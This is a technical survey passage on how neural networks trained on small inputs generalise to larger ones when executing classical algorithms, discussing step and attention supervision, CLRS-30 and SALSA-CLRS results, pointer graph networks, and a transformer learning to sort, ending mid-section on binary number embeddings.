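# Generalising from small to large inputs in neural algorithm execution when attention or intermediate steps are supervised

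## What does it mean for a network to run an algorithm on larger inputs?

In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train neural networks to carry out classical algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or finding shortest paths in a graph. The training inputs are usually small, for example lists of eight numbers or graphs of sixteen nodes. Size generalisation, usually called length generalisation for sequences, is a network's ability to stay accurate on inputs larger than any in its training data. Most networks lose accuracy as the input grows, and several groups have tried to prevent this with more detailed training targets. In step-level supervision, the targets include an algorithm's intermediate results as well as its final answer, and in attention supervision, they include the places in the input from which the network should read.

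An algorithm is correct on inputs of every size because its proof of correctness does not depend on size. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes this guarantee as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For sorting, the input must be a finite list of numbers, and the output then contains the same numbers in ascending order. Selection sort meets this postcondition by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining number and appending it to the output. If the output holds the k smallest numbers in order after k rounds, the next round appends the smallest of the rest, so the output then holds the k + 1 smallest in order, whatever the length of the list.

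A network learns its rule by fitting examples, and many different functions fit any finite set of small examples. If the training lists have at most eight numbers, a function that sorts all of those lengths correctly but fails on every list of nine gets a perfect training score. Even high accuracy on much longer inputs does not show that a network has learned the algorithm. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015), the Neural GPU learned binary addition and multiplication from answers alone, on numbers of up to 20 bits. Its best versions made no errors in tests of up to 2,000 bits, although only a few of 729 trained models got that far. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) then found that models with over 99% accuracy on long random sums typically failed when a carry ran through more than about 20 positions. Random binary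 inputs almost never contain such a carry, since a carry of k positions has probability 2⁻ᵏ.

Other early work used execution traces, which are records of every operation an algorithm performs. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a recurrent network on traces of bubble sort for arrays of up to 20 numbers. It could sort arrays of up to about 60 numbers. On longer arrays, its pointers moved across the array for the wrong number of steps. For addition, the same design trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and worked without error on numbers of up to 3,000 digits.

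Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, suspected that such networks pick up a dependence on the length of the training inputs. They trained the Reed and de Freitas design on traces of two-element arrays. It sorted all the two-element test arrays, 6.7% of those with three elements and none with eight. They then rewrote the traces recursively, so that each call started from a blank memory and ran for a bounded number of steps. Trained on these traces, the network sorted every array they tried, up to 90 elements. Both versions learned from full traces, so the generalisation also depended on how the traces divided up the work.

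### Breadth-first search as a network computation

Consider a graph with five nodes, A to E, and the edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. Breadth-first search from A finds every node that a path connects to A, in order of distance. Each node holds one bit, which is 1 once the search has reached it. At every step a node's bit becomes 1 if it is already 1 or if any neighbour's bit is 1:

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \max\Big(x_i^{(t)},\ \max_{j \in N(i)} x_j^{(t)}\Big)$$

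Here N(i) is the set of neighbours of node i. On the five-node graph the search takes three steps.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The search can also record a pointer from each node to its predecessor, the neighbour from which the search reached it. A points to itself, B and C point to A, and E points to D. D could point to B or C, so a tie-breaking rule picks B, the earlier node.

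Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained graph networks to imitate this update rule step by step, through a design called encode-process-decode. An encoder f turns each node's current input and its hidden vector from the previous step into a new vector. A processor P combines these vectors across the graph. A decoder g reads the predictions for that step, such as the reached bit, from the result:

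$$z_i^{(t)} = f\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad H^{(t)} = P\big(Z^{(t)}, E\big), \qquad y_i^{(t)} = g\big(z_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t)}\big)$$

Z and H contain the vectors of all nodes, and E contains the edge features, such as lengths. The network applies the same processor once for each step of the algorithm. None of the weights depend on the number of nodes, so a network trained on 16-node graphs will run unchanged on a 1,600-node graph, though its answers may no longer be correct.

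In most of these networks the processor works by message passing. Each node receives a message from every neighbour, combines the messages into one and updates its own vector:

$$h_i = U\Big(z_i,\ \max_{j \in N(i)} M(z_i, z_j, e_{ij})\Big)$$

M and U are learned functions, and the maximum is taken separately for each entry of the message. If M copies the neighbour's bit and U keeps the larger of that bit and the node's own, one round of message passing is exactly one step of breadth-first search. At step 2, node D receives 1 from B, 1 from C and 0 from E, so the maximum is 1.

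Some networks use a sum or a mean instead of the maximum, and this choice affects how they handle larger inputs. For node D the sum would be 2 and the mean two thirds, and a learned U could turn either into the right bit. But a node with 100 neighbours may receive a sum of 100, which no graph of 16 nodes can produce, or a mean of 0.01 if the search has reached only one of them. The maximum is always 0 or 1, however many neighbours the node has.

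Attention replaces the maximum with a weighted average. Node i computes a score s for each neighbour, and the softmax function converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, use this standard form:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

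The vector v is the content that a neighbour sends, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. A transformer working on a list applies the same formula, treating every item as a neighbour of every other. If D gives B and C a score of 2 each and E a score of 0, with τ = 1, the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the message is 0.94 where the exact rule gives 1. A decoder can still produce the right output despite an error of that size. However, each additional neighbour adds a positive term to the denominator, so at fixed scores the weight on B and C shrinks as the graph grows. This effect is called dispersion.

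### Hints, teacher forcing and rollouts

A hint is the recorded state of an algorithm at one step, used as a training target. For breadth-first search, the hints are the rows of the table above. The term comes from *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022). The decoder predicts the hint at each step, and the training loss is the sum of the errors on the hints and the final output. The error is cross-entropy for bits and pointers, and squared error for numbers. The benchmark also shortens the recorded histories so that, as far as possible, one round of message passing is enough to compute the next hint. For instance, textbook insertion sort moves a number backwards one place at a time, but the recorded version moves it to its final position for that pass in a single step.

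In the benchmark's baseline networks, the predicted hint is also part of the input to the next step. Under teacher forcing, the network receives the true previous state during training instead of its own prediction. If it wrongly marks E as reached at step 1, it still starts step 2 from the correct row, 1 1 1 0 0. This keeps training stable, but the network is never trained on inputs that contain its own mistakes. As a compromise, the CLRS baselines feed back the true hint with probability 0.5 at each step and the predicted hint otherwise.

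At test time the network gets no true hints and has to run on its own previous outputs, which is called a rollout. The evaluation runs the baselines for the same number of steps as the real algorithm, so a good score does not show that the network can tell when to stop.

Small error rates per step compound over long runs. Suppose a network gets each step entirely right with probability 0.99 and errors at different steps are independent. The probability of an error-free run is then about 85% for 16 steps (0.99¹⁶), 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000 steps. To complete nine out of ten 100-step runs without error, the network would need about 99.9% accuracy per step.

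Independence is a convenient assumption, and it can fail in either direction in breadth-first search. If the network misses D at step 2, B and C are still marked at step 3, so the network can mark D then. The search runs late but can still reach every node. If the network marks a node too early, the update rule never removes the mark and spreads it to that node's neighbours at the next step.

Errors also change the inputs to later steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point out that a correctly executed algorithm never enters an unfamiliar state, because its rules fix all the transitions. For example, the bits in breadth-first search are 0 or 1 on a graph of any size. A network's hidden vectors vary continuously, and on larger inputs they can drift away from the values seen in training. Low training error does not rule this out. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi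 (2026) found networks that reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs and still failed on deeper ones.

### Four kinds of training signal

The phrase "trained on the steps" can mean several things, which selection sort on the list 5, 2, 8, 3 can illustrate. In the mask, a 1 marks an item to ignore.

| Round | Number selected | Pointer (its position) | Mask for the next round | Output so far |
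|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 1 0 1 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 1 0 1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 1 1 1 | 2, 3, 5, 8 |

When only the final answer is supervised, the loss compares the network's output with the sorted list 2, 3, 5, 8. Every correct sorting algorithm produces this output, so the target contains no information about which one to follow.

When **intermediate states** are supervised, the loss also compares the partial outputs with the right-hand column, for example with 2, 3 after the second round. This specifies the order of the steps but not how the network finds the 3.

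In round 2 the network must also output a pointer to position 4, or produce the mask 0 1 0 1 for round 3. These targets specify which positions the network should attend to.

**A loss on the attention weights** compares the weights the network uses to read the list with target weights. Suppose the weights in round 2 are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and the target puts all the weight on position 4. The cross-entropy loss is then −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the weight on position 4 were 0.99, the loss would be about 0.01.

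Attention can give the highest weight to the right item and still pass the wrong value to the next layer. With the weights just given, position 4 has the highest weight, so a pointer that selects the maximum is correct. But the next layer receives the weighted average of the four numbers, which is 3.8 instead of 3. A loss on the attention weights penalises this blending directly, and a mask can reduce it by removing items from the average.

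The literature often groups together supervision of intermediate states, pointers or masks, and attention. In *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020), the last attention layer of a transformer also serves as its pointer, which helps to set the next mask, so a training target for the pointer is also a target for the attention weights. The CLRS hints for insertion sort combine an intermediate state, the current order of the list, with two markers for the positions the algorithm is working on. Comparing training with and without these hints therefore cannot separate the effect of the state from that of the markers. Veličković and colleagues tried a different kind of attention loss in their 2019 experiments, a penalty on the spread of attention, which encourages sharp weights without specifying which item should receive them.

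### The two standard tests

CLRS-30, the dataset in the 2022 benchmark, contains thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, known as CLRS after its authors' initials. They include algorithms for sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. The designers started from 94 candidates and dropped those with numerical answers, those with no known efficient solution and those that, like merge sort, need extra memory during the run. They represent every problem as a graph, so in sorting, for example, each list element is a node. Training inputs have at most 16 items and test inputs have 64. In the original experiments, a message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all the algorithms at 16 items but averaged 45% at 64.

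The baseline networks in CLRS-30 connect every node to every other, so the computation they need grows with the square of the input size. A graph of 1,600 nodes has about 1.28 million pairs. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a benchmark in which messages travel only along the edges of the input graph. It covers six graph problems: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, maximum spanning trees, maximal independent sets and eccentricity, which is the distance from a given node to the one furthest from it. Training uses 10,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. The test graphs have 16, 80, 160, 800 or 1,600 nodes and come from three families: random graphs like those in training, rings with a few rewired edges (Watts–Strogatz graphs) and triangulated points in the plane (Delaunay graphs).

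More nodes do not always mean a longer computation. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi measured the average distance breadth-first search has to cover to reach the furthest node in graphs from this benchmark. It rises only from 2.6 at 16 nodes to 4.1 at 800 on the random graphs, but reaches 17 at 800 nodes on the triangulated graphs. The number of neighbours also grows in CLRS-30. When each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of an edge, a node has on average 7.5 neighbours in a graph of 16 nodes and 31.5 in a graph of 64. A network can therefore handle one kind of growth and fail on another.

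Results also depend heavily on the accuracy measure. Node accuracy is the share of nodes that the network answers correctly, and graph accuracy is the share of graphs on which every node is correct. If a network gets every predecessor right in the five-node example except that it points D to C, its node accuracy is 80% and its graph accuracy is zero. The path through C is just as short, but the benchmark's tie-breaking rule requires B, so some errors in published scores may come from choosing a different, equally short path rather than from a failed search.

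At 1,600 nodes, node accuracy can be high while graph accuracy is near zero. On breadth-first search in the random graphs, Minder and colleagues report that a recurrent graph network called RecGNN, trained on final answers alone, reached 99.2% node accuracy but only 0.4% graph accuracy. With hints, node accuracy was 98.6% and graph accuracy was 0.0%. An error rate of 0.8% means an average of about 13 wrong nodes per graph. If those errors were independent, only about three graphs in a million would be fully correct. The observed 0.4% is higher, so the errors must cluster in some graphs or some training runs. With independent errors, node accuracy would have to reach 99.96% for half of all 1,600-node graphs to be fully correct.

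## What happened when graph networks were trained on every step?

In 2019, Veličković and colleagues trained graph networks on the steps of three algorithms: breadth-first search, the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths and Prim's algorithm for minimum spanning trees. An overlapping team extended the method in 2020 to algorithms that maintain a data structure. Researchers have since moved on to the CLRS-30 and SALSA-CLRS benchmarks, but the ablations in the 2019 and 2020 papers are still useful because they separate the effect of training on intermediate steps from that of the network's design.

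### Update rules and targets

Bellman-Ford stores at each node the length of the shortest path found so far from the source. At every step, each node checks whether a route through a neighbour would be shorter:

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(x_i^{(t)},\ \min_{j \in N(i)} \big(x_j^{(t)} + e_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

Here e is the length of the edge. The node's predecessor is the neighbour that gives the smallest sum. Suppose the five-node graph used earlier has edge lengths A–B 0.9, A–C 0.4, B–D 0.3, C–D 0.6 and D–E 0.5. After one step from A, B holds 0.9 and C holds 0.4. At the next step, D compares 1.2 through B with 1.0 through C, so it stores 1.0 and records C as its predecessor. One step later, E stores 1.5. The textbook algorithm starts every node except the source at infinity. The researchers replaced infinity with the length of the longest shortest path plus 1, which is 2.5 in this example.

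Prim's algorithm builds the cheapest tree that connects all the nodes. It starts from one node and keeps adding the outside node that has the lightest edge to the tree T:

$$i^{*} = \arg\min_{j \notin T}\ \min_{k \in T}\ e_{jk}$$

Starting from A, Prim's algorithm adds C, D, B and E in that order, with predecessors A, C, D and D. It adds one node per step, so it needs 99 steps for a graph of 100 nodes, whereas Bellman-Ford updates all nodes at once.

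| Algorithm | Targets at each step |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Reached bits; whether to stop |
| Bellman-Ford | Distances; predecessors; whether to stop |
| Prim | Next node to add; its predecessor; whether to stop |

The network learned breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford together. Its input at each step contained both the reached bits and the distances, and a single processor handled both. To choose a predecessor, a small scoring network rated each pair of neighbouring nodes, and a softmax turned the ratings into probabilities. The network also had to determine when to stop, which the later CLRS baselines do not.

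The training set contained 700 graphs of 20 nodes, 100 from each of seven families. Three families have a regular local structure: ladders, two-dimensional grids and random trees. The other four are Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge; Barabási–Albert graphs, which have a few highly connected hubs; graphs with four dense communities and few edges between them; and "caveman" graphs, which have four thinned-out cliques and some shortcuts. The main tests used five graphs per family at 20, 50 and 100 nodes. Edge lengths were random numbers between 0.2 and 1, so two routes almost never had the same length, and a wrong predecessor was an error rather than an equally good alternative.

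### Maximum, mean, sum and attention

The table gives the share of nodes with the correct shortest-path predecessor at the last step.

| Network | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing, maximum | 96.84% | 93.88% | 88.79% |
| Message passing, mean | 93.20% | 58.02% | 43.93% |
| Message passing, sum | 80.49% | 52.06% | 37.32% |
| Graph attention, best version | 60.37% | 49.71% | 44.90% |
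| Graph attention, also over non-edges | 63.99% | 48.51% | 41.80% |
| Recurrent network reading a list of edges | 47.04% | 35.24% | 27.31% |

The maximum and the mean are less than four points apart at the training size but 45 points apart at 100 nodes, so a test at 20 nodes would hardly have distinguished them.

The maximum suits Bellman-Ford because it can pick out the shortest route. If each neighbour adds the edge length to its distance and sends the negative of that sum, the largest value corresponds to the shortest route. Adding neighbours with longer routes does not change the result. The mean, however, changes with the number of neighbours, as it does in breadth-first search. If one neighbour offers a route of length 1 and all the others offer routes of length 3, the mean is 2.5 with four neighbours and 2.95 with forty, but the right answer is 1 in both cases.

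Sums also grow from step to step, by a factor of about d if every node adds up values of similar size from d neighbours. Five steps multiply the values by about 1,000 when d is 4 and by 1.4 million when d is 17. Density changes by roughly this much in the community graphs, where a community has 5 nodes in a 20-node graph and 25 in a 100-node graph. Each pair inside a community has a 70% chance of an edge, so the average number of neighbours within it rises from about 3 to about 17. At 100 nodes, Veličković and colleagues measured an infinite squared error for the distances predicted by the sum network, compared with 91.6 with the mean and 0.238 with the maximum.

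The attention networks did badly even at the training size, so dispersion on larger graphs cannot be the main reason for their low scores. The researchers had tried to sharpen attention with the entropy penalty mentioned earlier, which discourages spread-out attention, and with the Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the attention scores before the softmax so that training can approximate a choice of one neighbour. The 60.37% and 44.90% in the table are from the best version they found. The low scores may instead come from the attention networks' update rule, in which the length of an edge affects the weight given to a neighbour but not the content that the neighbour sends. The message-passing networks compute each message from both nodes and the edge together, so they can send the sum that Bellman-Ford needs.

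Breadth-first search needs no such sum. On graphs of 100 nodes, the best attention network marked 99.97% of nodes correctly, compared with 99.80% for the network using the maximum, 98.63% for the sum and 21.40% for the mean. The paper states that each of these networks can learn breadth-first search when trained on it alone, and attributes the mean network's failure to joint training, in which that network used most of its capacity on shortest paths.

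Later experiments also found that networks that aggregate by summing extrapolate poorly. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well on shortest paths, but networks that summed did not. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020) found no difference between aggregators on travelling-salesman problems within the range of training sizes. On larger graphs, the mean and the maximum did better than the sum, which did worse than even a network that ignored the graph's structure.

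The most recent test shows that summing over neighbours can make a network fail on large graphs even when it also takes a maximum. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used a network for breadth-first search that takes the maximum of the neighbours' reached bits and also averages the neighbours' hidden vectors and encoded bits. With averages, and without the number of neighbours as an extra input, all 23 training runs were exact on large graphs that were both deep and dense. With sums instead of averages, 15 of 23 runs failed, as did 10 of 23 under a training rule that blocks gradients between steps. Nodes in these test graphs had 15 to 18 neighbours, while the median in training was 5. Rescaling the sum of hidden vectors to its typical training size, without retraining, made 15 of the 25 failed networks exact, so the size of the sum explains many of the failures but not all.

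### From 100 to 1,500 nodes

Veličković and colleagues tested the maximum network on still larger graphs, again after training on 20 nodes.

| Nodes | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predecessors, last step | 96.84% | 93.88% | 88.79% | 76.46% | 72.74% | 67.66% |

At 1,500 nodes, the network gets about 485 predecessors per graph wrong. A route is read by following these pointers back to the source, and a single wrong pointer takes it off the shortest path. If errors were independent, a route of ten pointers would be correct 30% of the time at 100 nodes and 2% of the time at 1,500. Predecessor accuracy declines slowly for a graph 75 times the training size, but the network does not compute shortest paths reliably.

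Training on larger graphs helped a great deal. A network trained on graphs of 100 nodes identified 96.25% of predecessors correctly at 1,000 nodes, compared with 72.74% for one trained on 20. The best attention network, also trained on 100 nodes, reached 36.16%.

Accuracy also depended on the type of graph. At 100 nodes, the maximum network scored 97.83% on trees, 83.77% on grids and 79.65% on community graphs. A tree has only one route to each node, so the network has no lengths to compare. Grids have long routes on which an early mistake can spoil later steps, and nodes in community graphs have many more neighbours than those seen in training. When the training set contained only Erdős–Rényi graphs, accuracy at 100 nodes was 93.94% on the same family but 63.26% on trees. Training only on trees gave 97.33% on trees and 64.04% on community graphs. Some of the errors on larger graphs may therefore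 be due to unfamiliar local structure, which often changes along with size.

### How much did the intermediate targets add?

Two ablations removed parts of the maximum network's training signal, and a third changed the order in which it learned the two algorithms.

| Training | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of both algorithms together | 96.84% | 93.88% | 88.79% |
| Breadth-first search first, then Bellman-Ford | 95.54% | 88.74% | 83.16% |
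| Steps of Bellman-Ford only | 78.29% | 77.53% | 81.06% |
| Final predecessors only | 95.56% | 85.87% | 78.84% |

Without any intermediate targets, the network's accuracy is 1.3 points lower at 20 nodes (the training size), 8 points lower at 50 and 10 points lower at 100. In this comparison, step-level supervision improves accuracy mainly on graphs larger than those used in training.

However, the network trained on the steps of Bellman-Ford alone does not show this advantage. At 20 nodes it is 17 points worse than the network trained on final answers, at 50 it is 8 points worse, and at 100 it is only 2 points better. Nearly 8 points of the 10-point gap at 100 nodes appear only when the network also learns breadth-first search. The tables do not show how much scores vary between training runs, and the score for Bellman-Ford alone rises between 50 and 100 nodes, which suggests that differences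 of two or three points may be noise.

The paper's explanation for this gain is that the two algorithms share subroutines. In its notation, Y_A and Y_B are the outputs of the two algorithms and X is their common input. If the outputs share information beyond what the input provides, then knowing one reduces the uncertainty H about the other:

$$I(Y_A; Y_B \mid X) = H(Y_A \mid X) - H(Y_A \mid Y_B, X) > 0$$

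This argument has a gap because both algorithms are deterministic. The full input determines both outputs, so both entropies are zero. At most, the formula describes the uncertainty of a learner that has not yet worked out the answer.

A more concrete reason is that the reached bits are useful to Bellman-Ford itself. A finite number stands in for infinity, so a network given only distances has to distinguish unreached nodes from distant ones. That number also grows with the longest path in the graph, so on large graphs it can fall outside the training range. In joint training, the network receives a separate bit at every step that shows whether each node has been reached. The benefit may come from this better description of the algorithm's state as much as from learning a second task, and the 2019 experiments cannot distinguish the two.

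A follow-up with nearly the same network supports the main finding. In *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues (2021) trained the network on 15,000 graphs of 20 nodes from three families. On 100-node graphs, the error rate for Bellman-Ford predecessors was 25.3% with Bellman-Ford's own steps as targets and 26.1% with final answers alone. It fell to 9.6% when the network learned Bellman-Ford from final answers while also learning breadth-first search from its steps. Most of the improvement came from grids, where the error fell from 54% to 11%. On Erdős–Rényi graphs it fell only from 12.6% to 10.6%.

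The result also depended on the architecture. Xhonneux and colleagues built a second network with a separate, more expressive encoder for each algorithm. Its error rate was 9.5% when trained on final answers alone and 13% after joint training, so the second algorithm no longer helped. Learning the algorithms one after the other was less useful in both studies. In the 2019 experiments, results were more than five points worse at 100 nodes, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that reusing a pretrained processor did little or nothing to improve predecessor predictions.

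In *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the predecessor labels that different algorithms produce at each step. On the training graphs, 75% of the labels from breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford matched, while those from depth-first search matched each of the other two only 30% of the time. Training dissimilar algorithms together can therefore give the shared processor conflicting training signals.

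*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) examined a small network that takes the minimum over neighbours and had learned Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search in parallel, tracing which connections carry out each task. The network derived reachability from the shortest-path distance instead of learning a separate search procedure. This confirms that two such tasks can share computation, though here the search benefited from the distances, and in 2019 the benefit appeared to run the other way.

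### Prim's algorithm: the wrong order and the right tree

For Prim's algorithm, Veličković and colleagues measured how often the network picked the correct next node and how often it gave a node the correct predecessor in the tree.

| Maximum network | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next node, trained on steps | 87.85% | 63.89% | 41.37% |
| Predecessor, trained on steps | 93.23% | 91.14% | 90.02% |
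| Predecessor, final answers only | 71.02% | 49.83% | 23.61% |

The network can pick the wrong node more than half the time and still get nine out of ten predecessors right, because many orders of adding nodes lead to the same tree. In the five-node example, once the tree contains A, C and D, Prim's algorithm adds B and then E. If the network adds E and then B, both choices count as errors, but both nodes still have D as their predecessor, so the tree is correct.

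Some mistakes do change the tree. If the network adds B at the first step, the only available edge is A–B, so B points to A instead of D. The high predecessor score indicates that such mistakes were much less common than harmless changes of order.

Choosing the next node is also harder than choosing a predecessor, because the network has to compare every outside node that has an edge to the tree, while a node choosing its predecessor compares only its own edges. Larger graphs have more of these candidates, and their lightest edges are closer in weight, so a small error in a score is more likely to change which node is chosen. Xhonneux and colleagues observed the same pattern for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by processing one node at a time. On graphs with 100 nodes, the network picked the wrong next node 34% of the time but got only 6.4% of predecessors wrong.

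Step-level supervision made a far larger difference for Prim's algorithm than for Bellman-Ford. For Prim's, the difference was 66 points at 100 nodes and 22 points at the training size. The network trained on final answers did not add nodes one at a time, so the two networks differed in the form of their computation as well as their targets, and supervision does not account for all 66 points. For Dijkstra's algorithm, Xhonneux and colleagues kept the node-by-node computation in both conditions and gave the network trained on final answers the correct number of steps. At 100 nodes, that network's predecessor error was 19.4%, three times the error with step targets. This smaller difference is better evidence for the effect of the targets themselves.

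In 2020, Yan and colleagues' transformer, also trained on every step, solved Prim's algorithm at 100 nodes, so the graph networks' difficulty in choosing the next node was not inherent in step-by-step training.

### Learning where to send messages

In all these experiments, the graph was part of the input and didn't change during the run. Many efficient algorithms instead build their own links as they run. In *Pointer Graph Networks*, Veličković, Buesing and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict such links and pass messages along them.

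Their tasks concern connections in a changing graph, which starts with no edges. Each operation takes two nodes, u and v, and the network must predict whether a path connects them. In the easier task, the operation then joins u and v if they were not connected, and no edge ever disappears. The standard data structure for this is the disjoint-set union. Each node points to a parent, and following these pointers leads to a root that represents the whole connected group. Two nodes are connected if they have the same root, and joining two groups means pointing one root to the other. Whenever the algorithm looks up a root, it also points every node along the way directly to that root, which keeps later searches short.

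In the harder task, an operation on two connected nodes separates them by removing an edge. The data structure for this is the link/cut tree, which rearranges its pointers in complex ways. These pointers can differ greatly from the graph's edges.

At each operation, the pointer graph network works as follows:

1. An encoder combines the description of the operation with each node's hidden vector.
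2. The nodes exchange messages along the current pointers, in both directions, and take the maximum.
3. The network computes attention weights between all pairs of nodes. The highest weight in each row is that node's proposed new pointer.
4. A mask μ decides whether the node keeps its old pointer (μ = 1) or adopts the new one (μ = 0).

With Π for the table of pointers and a for the attention weights, the last two steps are:

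$$\Pi_{ij}^{(t)} = \mu_i\,\Pi_{ij}^{(t-1)} + (1-\mu_i)\,\big[\,j = \arg\max_k a_{ik}\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Training uses three losses: one on the answer to the query, one on the mask, and a cross-entropy loss that compares the attention weights with the true pointers. This last loss supervises attention in the strict sense. Messages then travel only along the selected pointers, which is a form of hard attention. Training uses teacher forcing for the pointers and the masks.

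The training set had 70 sequences of 30 operations on 20 nodes. The tests used 50 nodes with 75 operations and 100 nodes with 150. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect answers.

| Network | Disjoint sets, 20 nodes | Disjoint sets, 100 nodes | Link/cut trees, 20 nodes | Link/cut trees, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, all nodes linked | 0.892 | 0.733 | 0.558 | 0.401 |
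| No links between nodes | 0.870 | 0.547 | 0.515 | 0.441 |
| Pointer network without masks | 0.910 | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.353 |
| Pointer network | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.651 | 0.616 |
| Graph network given the true pointers | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.776 | 0.636 |

On disjoint sets, the pointer network is no better than the ordinary graph network at 20 nodes but far more accurate at 100. This advantage depends on the mask. Without it, the network replaces every pointer after every operation. In a test with 100 nodes and 150 operations, that means 15,000 choices, each of which can introduce an error. Pointer accuracy without the mask falls from 80.3% at 20 nodes to 20.3% at 100, compared with a fall from 76.9% to 55.0% with the mask.

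In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Pointer Graph Networks* (2020), one reviewer objected that the comparison was not entirely fair because the baselines had received less supervision. An ablation in the paper addresses this on link/cut trees with 100 nodes. Training the ordinary graph network with the pointer and mask losses, while still sending messages between all nodes, raised its score from 0.401 to 0.541. Sending messages only along the predicted pointers raised it further to 0.616. By this count, about two thirds of the gain came from the extra supervision and one third from restricting the messages, although the ordinary network's scores varied by 0.123 between runs.

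Supervising only the masks, which mark the nodes to update, and leaving the network to find its own pointers gave 0.558. Training the pointers by rewarding correct answers, instead of showing the true pointers, gave 0.524. The masks were therefore useful on their own, and supervising the true pointers as well added another 0.058.

The network could reach an F1 score of 0.866 with a pointer accuracy of only 55% because different sets of pointers can represent the same connected groups. The odd results for Prim's algorithm have a similar explanation. Veličković and colleagues examined a sequence of operations whose true data structure is one long chain. The network built a valid structure half as deep, which suits message passing better because information has fewer links to cross.

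On link/cut trees, using the true pointers gave no advantage at the largest size. With 200 nodes and 300 operations, the pointer network scored 0.636 and the network with the true pointers scored 0.619, a difference well within the variation between runs. The true pointers form longer paths as the input grows, but the network exchanges messages only once per operation. An intermediate target designed for a conventional computer can therefore be a poor fit for a network that works in a few parallel rounds.

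## How did a transformer trained on lists of 8 numbers sort lists of 100?

The first transformer that Yan and colleagues tested failed on long lists, although they had trained it on the intermediate steps of selection sort. The training lists had up to eight integers between 0 and 255. At each step, the network received the unsorted list and the numbers sorted so far, and was trained to output the next number. It got 93% of the numbers right on lists of eight, but fewer than 10% on lists of 100. The researchers then changed how the network tracks its progress. The new version, called a Neural Execution Engine (NEE), sorted lists of 100 without error.

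### How the ordinary transformer failed

The ordinary transformer has an encoder that reads the list and a decoder that writes the output one number at a time while attending to the encoded list. An output number counts as correct if it has the right value in the right position. If errors were independent, 93% accuracy per number would mean that only about 56% of eight-number lists were fully sorted.

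Many of the errors involved numbers of similar size. Given 132, 126, 131, 129, 127, 130, 128 and 125, the network produced the right sequence up to 130, then skipped 131. Longer lists are harder because they have more numbers to sort and, since the range of values is fixed, smaller differences between them. In a sorted list of eight random numbers between 0 and 255, neighbouring values are on average about 28 apart, compared with about 2.5 in a list of 100. The tests also included more lists made up of close numbers, 40% compared with 5% in training.

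Yan and colleagues made five changes to the transformer to help it tell close numbers apart. They encoded numbers in binary, strengthened the connections that carry a layer's input past the layer, and made three changes to how the network computes attention scores.

| Transformer | Correct numbers on lists of 8 |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.11% |
| Original with binary encoding | 96.67% |
| All five changes | 99.00% |
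| All changes except binary encoding | 89.56% |
| All changes except stronger connections | 95.89% |

The changes nearly solved the problem at the training length, but accuracy still fell steeply on longer lists. The researchers then plotted the decoder's attention on a long list, with one row for each number it produced. The first eight or so rows each had a distinct peak, but in later rows the attention was spread over many numbers, and the network often repeated the same number.

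### Binary number embeddings

A network has to turn each number into a vector before it can process it. The original transformer learned a separate vector for each of the 256 possible numbers, so training on 57 gave it no direct information about 58. The NEE instead learns one vector for each binary digit and adds up the vectors of the digits that are 1:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=0}^{7} x_i\, v_i$$

For example, 9 is 1001 in binary, so its embedding is v₀ + v₃. Eight vectors cover the whole range, and each appears in the embeddings of half the numbers.

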